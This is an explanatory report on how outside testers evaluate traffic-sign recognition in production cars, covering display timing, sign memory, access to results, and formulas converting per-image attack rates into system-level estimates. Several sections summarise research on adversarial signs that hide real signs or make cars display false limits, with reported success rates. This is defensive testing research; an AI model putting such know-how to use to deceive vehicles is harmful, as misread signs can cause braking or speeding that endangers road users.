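# Testing the traffic-sign recognition systems in production cars

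## How a car reads road signs and what a test has to find out

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) finds road signs in images from a car's forward-facing camera, identifies them and passes the result to the driver or to other functions in the car. The simplest systems show a small picture of the current speed limit on the instrument panel. Carlton and Eshete (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*, place this display at the lower end of a range that extends to cars that respond to signs without the driver.

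TSR is common. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, searched the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found evidence of camera-based TSR for 13 of them, all but Chevrolet and Subaru. This count may overstate how common TSR is, since a brand may fit it to only some of its cars. Kidd (2026), in *Reducing deaths and injuries from risky driving and big vehicles*, gives newer figures by model for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Of the 2025 models, 49.4% had a speed-limit display as standard, 16.3% offered one as an option and 34.3% had none. These displays can also take limits from a digital map, and Kidd does not separate the two sources, so the share of models that read signs with a camera may be lower. That share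 will probably grow, because cars will need a speed-detection system by 2027 to stay eligible for the institute's highest safety award, according to PropertyCasualty360's *IIHS to require speeding drunk driving detection for top safety picks* (2025).

### From the windscreen to the dashboard

Manufacturers keep their TSR software closed, so outsiders know its steps mainly from suppliers' accounts and published designs. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, from the chip maker Qualcomm, in detail. The design is for automated driving and, unlike ordinary TSR, uses lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), but the order of its steps is a fair guide to the simpler systems.

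A car travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, approaches a sign that lowers the limit to 80 km/h. At 200 metres, the sign may fill only 10 × 10 pixels of the camera image. A neural network first has to detect the sign by marking the small rectangle that probably contains it. Classification then assigns the rectangle to a type, such as "limit 80". Some networks, of which the YOLO family is the best known, do both in one pass. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify them.

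Detecting signs from a single image is unreliable. Lazar and colleagues tested their detector on scenes they had chosen for difficulty, with varying traffic, rapid changes of viewpoint and frequent obstructions. It found 73% of the signs, and 66% of its detections were real signs. The next step, tracking, therefore links the rectangles from successive images into one history for each physical sign. The software can then discard a false detection that appears in only one image, or keep track of a sign when a lorry briefly blocks the view.

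Perspective makes a sign hard to track because the sign grows faster in the image as the car approaches. Its width is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign 10 pixels wide at 200 metres is 20 pixels wide at 100 metres and 100 pixels wide at 20 metres. At a constant speed, its rate of growth is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. If the car is travelling at 30 metres a second, the sign widens by 1.5 pixels a second at 200 metres and by 150 pixels a second at 20 metres. Standard trackers assume that an object crosses the image at constant speed. In the same difficult scenes, two of them removed some false detections but also lost real signs, and the share of signs found fell to 68% and 69%. Lazar and colleagues added terms for acceleration (*a*) and the change in acceleration (*j*), which gives a predicted position of *x* + *v*Δt + *a*Δt²/2 + *j*Δt³/6 after a time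 Δt. The share of signs found rose to 74%, and 71% of the detections were real. Over a much larger set of 221,068 driving sequences, the full pipeline missed 0.49% of the signs that people had labelled by hand. These two results come from different scenes, and neither is a general miss rate for the design.

A system can read a sign correctly and still apply a limit that isn't meant for its car. For example, a 60 sign on a motorway exit is visible to cars that stay on the motorway, and Mobileye (2023), a large supplier of driver-assistance chips, says exit signs commonly mislead basic systems. Its own software assigns each sign to a lane and reads supplementary text, such as text restricting a limit to school hours or to vehicles above a certain weight. It also handles signs that imply a limit without stating one, such as the town-name signs that begin an urban limit in parts of Europe. The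 Qualcomm design discards signs that are too far from the drivable area, more than 100 metres away or facing the other way. A separate classifier then checks whether the remaining signs apply to the car's path.

Many cars combine the camera with a map. The EU's rules on intelligent speed assistance (ISA), the function that tells the driver the limit and warns or intervenes above it, accept a camera, a map or both. *Speed Assist*, a chapter of Tesla's Model 3 manual, warns that the map can give the wrong limit, either because the car misjudges which road it is on and shows the limit for the road next to it, or because the stored limit is out of date. Tesla's cars also take conditional limits, such as those for certain hours or weather, from the map and show them below the main one, but the driver has to work out whether they are in force. A car that shows 80 after an 80 sign may have read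 the sign or taken the limit from the map, and a tester cannot tell which from the display.

The software may not display a speed limit as soon as it has identified it. Three of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested showed a new limit only when they were halfway past the sign, which is reasonable, since the new limit begins there. These cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its position, a design known as spatial memorization. If the system is too uncertain, the driver may see no number. Tesla's screen may leave out the speed-limit sign, and the display described in Hyundai's *Intelligent Speed Limit Assist Operation* shows three dashes.

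Other functions then use the result. IIHS's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) defines ISA to include advisory systems, which warn a speeding driver, and active systems, which stiffen the accelerator or limit power and which the driver can typically override. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, can also use the limit, though systems differ in how much the driver has to do. In a Tesla, the driver touches the speed-limit sign on the screen to adopt the detected limit. Ford's *What is Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control* describes a system that changes the set speed to 50 mph when it detects a 50 mph limit. Kia's *Auto set speed change (if equipped with navigation)* describes a function that starts once the driver's set speed equals the posted limit. The set speed then follows later changes in the limit automatically,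 on roads with limits above 45 mph. In Kidd's figures, cruise control that takes account of the speed limit was standard on 21.2% of 2025 models and optional on 10.9%.

### Why errors matter

As long as the car only displays the limit, the driver can catch an error before it affects the car's speed. A wrong number may mislead a driver who missed the sign, but most of the time it is just annoying. Mobileye points out, however, that false alerts lead drivers to ignore later ones or switch the system off, and its benefit is then lost. IIHS counts 11,288 deaths in speed-related crashes in the United States in 2024, 29% of all road deaths, and cites field trials in which drivers with ISA sped less.

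When cruise control or active ISA uses the limit, the same error can change the car's speed. If the false limit is too low, the car may brake unexpectedly on a fast road, and Mobileye warns of rear-end collisions. If it is too high, the car may speed up. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) contrasts a 20 limit misread as 70 with a school-crossing sign misread as a cycle-crossing sign, a much milder error because both signs tell the driver to watch out. An error count would not distinguish between these mistakes, so a tester needs to record which sign the system misread, what it read instead, and how the car responded.

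### The basic terms

A **production system** is the TSR system as sold in a car, such as a rented 2023 family saloon, with closed software and hardware. An outsider can do only **black-box testing** on it, seeing its outputs but not its internals. For example, the tester drives past a 25 mph sign and notes what the dashboard shows. In **white-box testing**, the tester can also see the internals. For example, a tester can run an open sign-reading network on a computer and inspect its parameters and its score for every possible sign. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the same terms for attackers, where a white-box attacker is one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture.

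According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that a model misclassifies. A program can send that many pictures to an online service quickly, but if each query is a five-minute drive past a sign, 1,000 queries take more than 80 hours.

Testers therefore often begin with a **substitute classifier** (many papers call it a "surrogate model"), an open model that stands in for the production system. Wang and colleagues used versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN in place of the closed software in four cars. Researchers can use such a model to develop an **adversarial sign**, which is a sign or picture altered or designed so that a recognition system misreads it. NIST gives the example of a road sign that a classifier misread because of black and white stickers. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it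 report a sign that is not there. If an error found on the substitute also occurs on a model that was not used to find it, this is called **transfer**. It occurs, for example, when Faster R-CNN fails to recognize an altered stop sign on a computer and a car then also fails to show the sign on its display.

**Ground truth** is the correct answer, established independently of the car, against which a tester scores it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) distinguishes the "applicable speed limit", which is the legal maximum for the road and the category of vehicle, from the "perceived speed limit", which is what the system obtained. If a car stays on a motorway with a limit of 120, passes an exit sign for 60 and displays 60, the camera has read the sign correctly, but the output is wrong because the ground truth is 120.

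### Three questions a test may ask

A tester may want to know how often the system reads signs correctly on ordinary roads, how well it reads signs that are worn, unusual or slightly changed, or whether someone can deliberately mislead it. These questions need different tests, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others, though people tend to call all three "reliability".

Accuracy on ordinary roads is an average, so it can hide failures on rare signs. The European approval test requires a system to give the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the distance driven, but it excludes signs with significant fading, damage or vandalism, signs covered by snow or leaves, and weather that affects visibility. A system could therefore pass while misreading every badly faded sign. Including these signs would not help much, because they are rare. If 20 signs in 1,000 are badly faded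 and a system misreads only those 20, it still scores 98%.

To learn how a system copes with poor signs, a tester has to seek them out or vary the conditions on purpose, and report the results for each condition separately. The Tesla manual is a useful place to start because it lists where the manufacturer expects trouble: heavy rain, snow and fog, direct sunlight, a dirty windscreen, concealed signs, and digital or temporary ones. Good results in these conditions don't prove that the system can resist deception, because an attacker, unlike rain or rust, searches for the particular change to a sign that does the most harm.

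A test of deliberate deception has to look for the worst case, because an attacker needs only one method that works reliably. Wang and colleagues first drove their four cars past unaltered signs, three times for each of five pairings of car and sign type, and the display was correct in all 15 runs. They then tried 30 combinations of car, sign type, attack method and substitute classifier. The altered sign had no effect in 28 of them. In the other two, both with the same car, it kept the stop sign off the display in all three runs, although that car had read the unaltered stop sign correctly every time. The average success rate of 6.67% therefore understates the risk for that model. Three runs per combination is a small sample, and the cars moved at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright sun, but the result is enough to show that a perfect score on unaltered signs does not rule out a reliable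 deception.

The later *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its attacks made production cars display a false 5 km/h limit or a false children-crossing warning in 97% of runs, with ten passes per scenario. Wang and colleagues may have had far less success because they tried to hide signs. If a car remembers the signs it has detected, hiding one works only if the car misses it all along the approach, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once.

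Resistance to deception is also a poor measure of how well a car reads signs in ordinary driving. Two of the four cars in the earlier study did not support stop signs at all, so hiding a stop sign could not change what they reported. A car may pass a test with hidden speed-limit signs only because it takes its speed limits from a map. And the motorway exit sign can make a car slow down in fast traffic even though it is clean, standard and unaltered.

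## What an outside tester can observe, and why the car usually has to move

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman built a laboratory rig in which a camera photographed signs on a television screen (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, 2019). They wanted to use a production traffic-sign recognition system in the rig, but it "can only be used when the car is in motion". They therefore used a substitute classifier in the laboratory and tried a real car only later, on a track.

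They gave no reason why the car had to move, but the reason determines how a tester can get round the problem. If the software only needs a speed signal, rollers under the wheels can supply one, but they won't help if it needs the car's position on a map to change.

### Why a standing car may show nothing

The simplest explanation is a speed threshold. The TSR software may stay off, or keep the display blank, until the car measures a high enough speed. According to Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, a speed-limit sign appears only at about 1 km/h or faster. Mazda also sets upper limits of about 60 km/h for no-entry signs and 65 km/h for stop signs, so a tester who drives too fast may not see those signs displayed either. Other camera functions can have much higher thresholds. The lane-departure warning in the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit that owners can add to an existing car,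 works only above 55 km/h, according to *MobilBye* (2019).

The European Commission requires an ISA system to display the speed limit while the car is exceeding it. Manufacturers may show the limit all the time, but they may also leave the display blank at lower speeds. With a car that leaves it blank, the tester would have to drive past a 50 sign at more than 50 km/h to see the result.

Peszleg, Jagicza and Józsa (2024), in *Vehicle in the Loop Testing of Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, also state that a car must be moving for its TSR to work normally. They put a Lexus on a roller test bench, which turned its wheels while it stayed in place, and showed it a simulated road on a television. The car displayed the speed-limit signs from that road. This is consistent with a speed threshold but does not prove one, because the simulated road was moving too. A run with turning wheels and a still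 picture would separate the effect of wheel speed from that of the moving picture.

The best-documented reason the car has to move is that many cars, including three of those Wang and colleagues tested, show a new limit only when they reach the sign. Manufacturers describe the same behaviour in other cars. According to Volvo's *Road Sign Information*, the limit appears if the car passes the sign, and Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System* refers to the limit the car has just passed. A diagram in Mazda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System (TSR)* marks separate points on the road for recognizing a speed-limit sign and displaying it. If one of these cars stands still in front of a sign, its display won't change, even if the camera has read the sign correctly.

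The change may also come after the car passes the sign. European rules allow the system up to two seconds, which is 60 metres at 108 km/h. Below 20 km/h, they allow up to 10 metres instead. A tester who stops level with the sign may therefore stop before the change.

Stop signs are different because a driver needs to know about them in advance. Mazda's system shows a stop sign as soon as the camera recognizes it, and the conditions include a maximum speed but no minimum. A stationary car may therefore display a stop sign even if it has to move before displaying a speed limit.

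A rule about when the dashboard changes may not fully explain the problem at Harman. Morgulis and colleagues later took their car's results from the CAN bus, the car's internal message network. If the system had sent those messages as soon as the camera identified a sign, they could have tested the car standing still in the laboratory. Either the system also sent the messages only once the car passed the sign, or something else stopped it from working at a standstill.

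Tracking is a more speculative explanation. The software might use a sign's growth in the image to confirm that it is a real roadside sign, and reject a sign that stays the same size. This is an inference from published designs, and the observations above can be explained without it. A tracker may need only repeated detections, which a stationary camera can also provide. It would take 20 nearly identical pictures a second at the rate that Wang and colleagues treat as common.

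Finally, the car may need to move for map matching, which compares its position and direction of travel with a digital map to work out which road it is on. Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)* uses the front camera, the navigation system or both. In some markets, Volvo offers its function only with map data, and some Mazda models need a navigation card in the slot before TSR works. Satellite positioning is poor at showing which way a stationary car is facing, so a system that depends on a map may have to wait until the car moves. This need to wait is an inference, although Honda lists speed and direction of travel among the conditions that affect whether its system reports the limit accurately.

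Map matching cannot explain every case. The Lexus on the rollers displayed limits shown on a television although its position never changed. Wang and colleagues put temporary signs on the roof of a car park, where no map could have contained them, and their cars still displayed the limits. They also found no mention of map data for 12 of the 13 brands with TSR, including every brand they tested. This second argument is weak. They tested four cars from a list of five that included a Mazda and a Toyota, so they must have tested at least one of those two. Both manufacturers describe using navigation data in their manuals, though perhaps for other models or markets. The rooftop signs are much better evidence that a camera alone can supply the limit.

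A car may also need some driving before the test begins. The European approval procedure lets a manufacturer request up to 100 km of driving on urban and rural roads, in traffic, to calibrate the sensors. If a new car goes straight into a laboratory, its errors may come from uncalibrated sensors rather than from the signs.

### What later cars register at a standstill

The 2019 statement does not distinguish between detecting a sign and displaying the result. Wang and colleagues separated the two in tests on 2023 and 2024 car models. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, and drove the car past the spot up to a minute later. Three of the four cars detected the sign while stationary but displayed the speed limit only when they passed the spot where it had been.

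This also narrows down why the car has to move. These three cars cannot have required the sign to grow in the image before accepting it, because they displayed it without that growth. The camera image cannot have triggered the display either, because the sign was no longer there. These cars use spatial memorization, so the software must have tracked the car's own movement towards the remembered position. The experiment does not rule out a speed threshold that applies once per journey, since the cars had presumably driven to their starting positions with the system running.

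The fourth car could read only stop signs and retained none of them. It may have recognized each sign and dropped it as soon as the sign disappeared, or it may not have recognized any while stationary.

Detection at a standstill lets a tester fix the distance, angle and viewing time, which are hard to hold constant in a moving car. It saves little driving, because each speed-limit result still requires a drive past the spot. If one second is enough for detection, a helper who carries a sign across the camera's view during setup may also contaminate the next run, because the dashboard may then show that earlier detection.

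### Where a tester can take the result from

Results are easiest to read from the dashboard, but it gives the least information. The table compares it with four other levels of access. A confidence score is a model's numerical rating of how strongly the image supports a possible answer.

| Level of access | What the tester gets | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard display | The sign that the driver sees, and when it appears | Camera images, confidence scores, signs that the software found but did not show, and often whether the limit came from a map |
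| CAN bus messages | The result as data with exact times, sometimes with details that the display omits | Camera images, usually the confidence scores, and the reason for an error |
| Retrofit camera unit | The display and alerts of a complete system that the tester can fit to different cars | The unit's images and scores, and how the car's own system would respond |
| Camera removed from a car | The camera's messages in response to pictures that the tester controls | Usually the scores, and what the rest of the car would do with the messages |
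| Manufacturer's logs | Potentially the images, scores and intermediate results | The logs themselves, for most outsiders, and often the reason for an error even with the logs |

A tester who relies on the dashboard can film it and note the time of each change. Cars that follow the European rules and display the limit all the time also make a quiet sound at every change, unless the driver has turned it off, which makes the change easier to find in a recording. A second camera can film the road. Peszleg and colleagues used one because they had no access to the images from the Lexus's built-in camera. When they replaced one television with two, the Lexus missed a 30 km/h sign that it had read before, each time they repeated the test. Their recordings showed where the signs appeared in the view, but they never found the cause. An added camera has its own position, lens and exposure, so a sign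 that looks clear in its recording may have been blurred or too bright in the car's own image.

Recording CAN bus messages gives better timing than reading a screen. An outside tester first has to work out which numbers in a message stand for which sign, since manufacturers rarely publish the key. Even then, the messages may contain only the system's final result. Morgulis and colleagues recorded their car's TSR output from the CAN bus and found four outcomes with adversarial signs: the car reported the original limit, reported the false one, did not react, or stopped reading signs for about a minute. They had not expected the freeze and could not explain it without access to the software.

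A tester using a retrofit unit doesn't need access to the car's own network. The Mobileye 630 PRO, for example, has a camera under the rear-view mirror and a small display in front of the driver. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University projected false signs near a car fitted with this unit, varying their shape, colour, size and other properties. The unit rejected signs with the wrong shape but accepted signs with the wrong colours. A tester can therefore infer a rule in closed software by varying the signs and watching only the display. That rule applies to the unit tested, and a factory-fitted system may behave differently even if its chip comes from the same supplier.

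A camera removed from a car can run on a bench in front of a screen. In some designs the sign-reading software is inside the camera unit, and its messages may include the type of sign, its estimated position, whether the car has passed it, and a warning if dirt or glare blocks the view. Some units also identify signs in still pictures, which is further evidence that detection does not always need motion. The tester may have to simulate the messages the camera normally receives from the rest of the car, such as the vehicle's speed. The tester can then check directly for a speed threshold by changing the reported speed while the picture stays the same.

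Manufacturers can see much more, but driving is expensive for them too. Yamauchi explains in *Virtual Simulation Environment for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* that Mazda built a simulated environment for developing its TSR because validation in real vehicles takes enormous time and money. Little of what manufacturers know reaches outsiders. European rules require them to tell approval authorities how much drivers use ISA and how often drivers override the limit, and to describe the system's sensors and map sources. These disclosures don't include the number of misread signs. The rules also restrict what ISA may record about individual cases of speeding, so a production car may hold no useful history of the limits it detected.

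Even with full access to the system, a tester could not explain every error. Utesch, Brandies and colleagues point out in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars* that a neural network's source code describes how the network learns, not how it will react to a particular scene. Its decision rules are stored in the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, which training adjusts. The same input always produces the same output, but two scenes that look identical to a person may differ enough in the camera image to produce different results. Utesch and colleagues therefore propose studying such systems the way experimental psychologists study people, by changing the situation, observing the response and building a model of the hidden process. Nassi and colleagues' work with shapes and colours is a small example of this approach.

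### What a missing display can mean

Suppose a tester drives past an altered stop sign and the dashboard shows nothing. The camera may not have found the sign. The software may have found the sign but rejected it because something about it looked wrong. Or the car may not support stop signs.

Production cars differ in which signs they recognize. Only one of Wang and colleagues' four cars recognized both stop signs and speed limits. Morgulis and colleagues chose speed-limit signs in 2019 because most commercial systems could not recognize any others. Support can also depend on the country. On some Mazda models, TSR may be inactive because the navigation card is missing. A later manual, Mazda's *How to Use the Traffic Sign Recognition System (TSR)*, describes a system that works without the card but may then show the wrong sign.

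A camera can miss a supported sign for reasons that have little to do with the sign. Mazda lists several, including heavy luggage that tilts the car, incorrect tyre pressures and an object on the instrument panel that reflects in the windscreen. Honda warns that a hot interior can shut down the camera's sensing system, which could happen if a test car stands in the sun between runs.

Rejection is the hardest case to identify, and researchers have scored a blank display in opposite ways. Morgulis and colleagues counted no reaction to an adversarial sign as a failed attack, because they considered ignoring such a sign a valid defence. Wang and colleagues were testing attacks that hide real signs, so they counted a blank display as a success. Both choices make sense for the attack being tested, but anyone comparing the two success rates needs to know about the difference.

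When a car misses a speed-limit sign, its display may keep showing the previous limit instead of going blank, as Mazda's can. If the display already shows 50 and the car misses another 50 sign, the display is right by accident, so the tester should make sure that the limit before the sign is different. Mazda's display also drops a limit after the car has exceeded it by a certain amount for a certain distance, and a tester who drives too fast could mistake this for a recognition error.

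The European rules make some of these cases easier to tell apart. A car must give one signal when no limit is available and a different one when the system has failed, for example because something is covering the camera. If it displays a limit it has only assumed, it must put a question mark beside the number. A tester should record which of these appeared, since "no sign shown" could describe either of the first two signals or an ordinary blank screen.

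When a car displays nothing after passing an altered sign, the most useful check is to drive past an unaltered sign of the same type, at the same place and speed. If the car displays that sign, it supports the type and can read it in those conditions, so the alteration is the likely cause of the blank display. The tester still cannot tell whether the software failed to detect the altered sign or detected it and then rejected it without access to intermediate results, such as the rectangles the network marked in each image.

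## Deciding what counts as a failure: single images or what the driver sees

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 50 metres before a sign in 3.6 seconds. At 20 images a second, its camera takes about 72 pictures of the sign in that time. A tester who runs a substitute classifier on a recording of the approach gets a frame-level result for each image, whereas testing from inside the car gives a single system-level result, which is what the car shows or does when the driver has to respond to the sign.

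Results for single images can differ widely from what the driver sees. If the classifier misses the sign in 36 of the 72 images, it scores 50%, yet the car may display the sign correctly on every drive because it needs to recognize it in only a few images. Failure in a production system should normally be judged by what the car displays, since the driver never sees the results for single images.

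Wang and colleagues judge the display at the moment the driver needs it, which is when the car passes a speed limit sign or before it reaches a stop sign. If the display is correct at that moment, it doesn't matter how many images the software misread on the way. However, the display doesn't always show what the camera read. In a Belgian road test, a Tesla recognized one limit and displayed another.

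### What an average over images leaves out

Most studies of adversarial signs report a frame-level score. The researchers divide the car's approach to the sign into short segments, often five metres long, calculate the attack's success rate across the images in each segment, and average those rates.

The average success rate of an attack depends on how far from the sign the car's approach begins. For example, Wang and colleagues give an average of 56.8% over the last 30 metres for RP2, a published method of hiding stop signs, against the YOLO v2 detector. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives the same measurements but continues them out to 45 metres. The average over that longer distance is 71.2%, because the detector never found the altered sign in the three extra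 segments.

Beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 missed every stop sign, altered or not, so the alteration did not cause those misses. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one (76.2% against 71.3% of images in the nearer part of that range, and 34.6% against 31.3% in the farther part). The alteration reduced detection only within the last 10 metres. A frame-level score for an altered sign therefore means little without the score for an unaltered sign at the same distances.

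An average also doesn't show the order of the errors. A detector that misses 18 of 72 images loses the sign for at most a twentieth of a second at a time if the misses are isolated, but for almost a second if they are consecutive. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) examined this difference for an automated car following another vehicle. The car avoided collisions more often as its detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further improvement. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect.

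Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, pointed out that a moving camera captures a sign from many distances, and that an alteration that works at one distance may fail at another. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With one type of alteration, the detector found 45% as many altered signs as unaltered ones at 0.5 metres and 96% as many at 1.5 metres. They concluded that a car would make the right decision most of the time.

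The evidence was weak because the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, and one alteration, designed to fool a different model, worked better from further away. Later attacks also worked over a much wider range of distances. But Lu and colleagues were right that a tester has to consider the car's whole approach to the sign.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested attacks on stop signs with a simulated car. They filmed altered signs beside a real road, at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each of four detectors found them. The simulator then dropped stop-sign detections at random, at the miss rates measured for each distance, and passed the rest to software for tracking, planning and braking. For five combinations of attack and detector, the attack's average success rate in single frames ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. But the car never crossed the stop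 line in ten runs of each combination at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The car stopped because its tracker always registered the sign before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, the braking distance was about 15 metres. At 15 to 20 metres, the detector still found one of the altered signs in 90.4% of images. The attack worked better from further away, where the car did not yet need to brake.

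The tracker's settings can change the outcome even when the frame-level results stay the same. A typical tracker starts to follow an object after detecting it in a set number of consecutive images and drops it after missing it in a set number. The driving software Baidu Apollo uses four and six images, and Autoware.AI uses three and five. In a further test at 35 mph with gentle braking, one attack made the car cross the stop line in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware's. With harder braking, the attack failed in every run with either software's settings.

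Combining images also reduces ordinary errors. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested a network on ten-image series of German signs, with added effects such as rain, darkness and dirt. The network misread 7.89% of the single images. When they took a majority vote of its readings up to each image, the error rate fell to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

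A benchmark score from a standard set of photographs may overstate how well a system reads single images from a moving car, and may still understate how well it does when it combines several images. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) found that three published models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on a standard measure of detection when tested on driving video instead of still images. Video includes blur, glare and partly hidden signs that curated photographs tend to leave out. The researchers' own system combined the last five readings of each sign, which raised its classification accuracy by 10.58 points over reading each image separately.

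### How long a car keeps a sign in memory

Ordinary trackers usually keep a lost object for less than three seconds. Wang and colleagues suspected that production cars keep signs for much longer, because attacks that worked well on open models mostly failed on the four cars they tested.

They checked this in the experiment with parked cars, showing each sign for 1 or 3 seconds and hiding it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds before they drove past. They ran each combination three times.

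A speed limit counted as remembered if it appeared as the car drove past the empty spot, and a stop sign counted if it stayed on the display until the car passed that spot. In every run, three of the four models still held the sign after the full 60 seconds.

These results show that a car needs at most one second of viewing to memorize a sign, and may need much less. The memory lasts at least 60 seconds. Spatial memorization is the most natural explanation, although a memory with a time limit of several minutes would have produced the same results.

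The time needed may also differ in a moving car. A parked car gets a steady view of the sign at one size, whereas a moving car gets a changing view with some blur. The experiment could not separate these effects.

The testers in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* moved the car away from the site after each drive past a false sign and made sure it had cleared its memory, so that the sign would not affect the next run.

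### Estimating the system-level result from single images

Few testers have the resources to drive several cars past every sign they want to study, so Wang and colleagues derived two formulas that estimate the system-level result from frame-level results. The formulas give SysHA, the estimated success rate of a hiding attack, and SysAA, the estimated success rate of an appearing attack.

Let *d* be the distance from which the classifier can detect the unaltered sign, *v* the car's speed, and *t* the shortest time in which the car can memorize a sign. The car travels *vt* in that time, so the approach contains *d*/(*vt*) stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorize the sign. If *d* is 30 metres, *v* is 10 metres a second and *t* is half a second, there are six stretches of 5 metres each.

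Against a car with spatial memorization, a hiding attack has to succeed in all six stretches. If the outcomes in each stretch are independent, the probability of this is the product of the six success rates.

In practice, a tester may have measured the success rate over segments of some other length. Suppose there are *n* equal segments with success rates *f*₁ to *f*ₙ. Each segment is *d*/*n* long, so it contains *d*/(*nvt*) of the stretches, and the formula gives each stretch the success rate of the segment it lies in. Each rate is therefore raised to that power:

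SysHA = *f*₁^(*d*/(*nvt*)) × *f*₂^(*d*/(*nvt*)) × … × *f*ₙ^(*d*/(*nvt*))

An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. It fails in a stretch with probability 1 − *f*, and it fails overall only if it fails in every stretch, so:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)^(*d*/(*nvt*)) × (1 − *f*₂)^(*d*/(*nvt*)) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)^(*d*/(*nvt*))

If an approach has two segments, and an attack never works in one and always works in the other, its average success rate is 50%. For a hiding attack, the car detects the sign in the segment where the attack fails and stores it, so SysHA is 0 × 1 = 0%. For an appearing attack, the car stores the false sign from the segment where the attack works, so SysAA is 1 − (1 × 0) = 100%.

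The gap is nearly as large when the attack's success rate is the same in every segment. If that rate is 0.5 in each of five segments of length *vt*, SysHA is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and SysAA is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The average success rate is 50% for both.

SysHA also avoids the problem with distant segments. If the detector can't find the sign in an extra five-metre segment, the success rate there is 1. Including that segment would raise an average, but it doesn't change SysHA, which multiplies the rates.

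Wang and colleagues applied the formula to three published methods of hiding stop signs: RP2, SIB and FTE. They tested each attack on the model it was designed for (a white-box test), which should favour the attacker.

| Attack and detector | Average over images, 0–30 m | Lowest rate in any 5 m segment | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 10.0%, at 5–10 m | 6.6% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 56.6%, at 5–10 m | 45.1% |
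| FTE on YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 3.1%, at 15–20 m | 5.2% |

RP2 and FTE each have a weak segment in which the car would probably detect the sign. SIB has no segment that weak and keeps about half of its original score. FTE's SysHA is higher than its lowest segment rate because a car may travel more than five metres before it can memorize a sign. At 30 mph, a car travels 13 metres in one second.

Nobody outside the manufacturers knows *t* for these cars, so the figures in the last column are averages over 20 values of *t*, from 0.05 to 1 second, and three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph. For SIB at 35 mph, the formula gives 74% if the car needs a full second and 0.2% if it needs only one image, so the 45.1% is not a prediction for any particular car.

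The formulas can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the white-box test, the hiding version of SIB was about three times as successful as the appearing version when judged by single images. At the system level, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing.

### Where the model is weak

The formulas multiply success rates, which assumes that the result in one stretch of road is independent of the result in the next. This assumption is doubtful, because neighbouring images show the same sign in the same light through the same windscreen.

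Groß and colleagues used their series of sign images to test the assumption that errors in separate images are independent. They estimated the probability of an error in each image and multiplied the estimates. The result was far too low, because conditions that stay constant or change slowly, such as haze or a dirty lens, made the network repeat its mistakes.

If each image had an independent 7.89% chance of an error, a rough calculation from their figures suggests that at least five of the ten readings would be wrong in only about 0.05% of series. The majority vote at the tenth image was actually wrong in 3.69% of cases, more than 60 times as often.

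How much the errors in successive images depend on one another varies with their cause. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, compares two reasons why a system might misjudge the position of an oncoming car. If rain is interfering with the sensor, the errors can be independent of one another, given that it is raining. If the car's surface reflects light awkwardly, the error will keep recurring. An altered sign is more like the reflective car, since its pattern stays the same throughout the approach, although its size and angle in the image change.

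Dependence between segments makes the true success rates less extreme than those the formulas give. In the example with a success rate of 0.5 in each of five segments, the light on a given day might make the attack work either in all five or in none. Hiding and appearing attacks would then both succeed on 50% of drives, instead of 3.1% and 96.9%. The rates for real cars are probably somewhere in between, so SysHA is probably too low and SysAA too high.

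Another problem is that the model takes the share of images in which an attack works as the probability that it works for a whole stretch. This treats the images within a stretch as all alike and those in the next stretch as unrelated to them, and neither assumption is realistic. Suppose *t* is one second, so that a stretch contains 20 images, and the detector reads each image correctly half the time at random. A car that needed 20 correct readings in a row would almost never get them, so a hiding attack would nearly always succeed. The model would give it a 50% chance.

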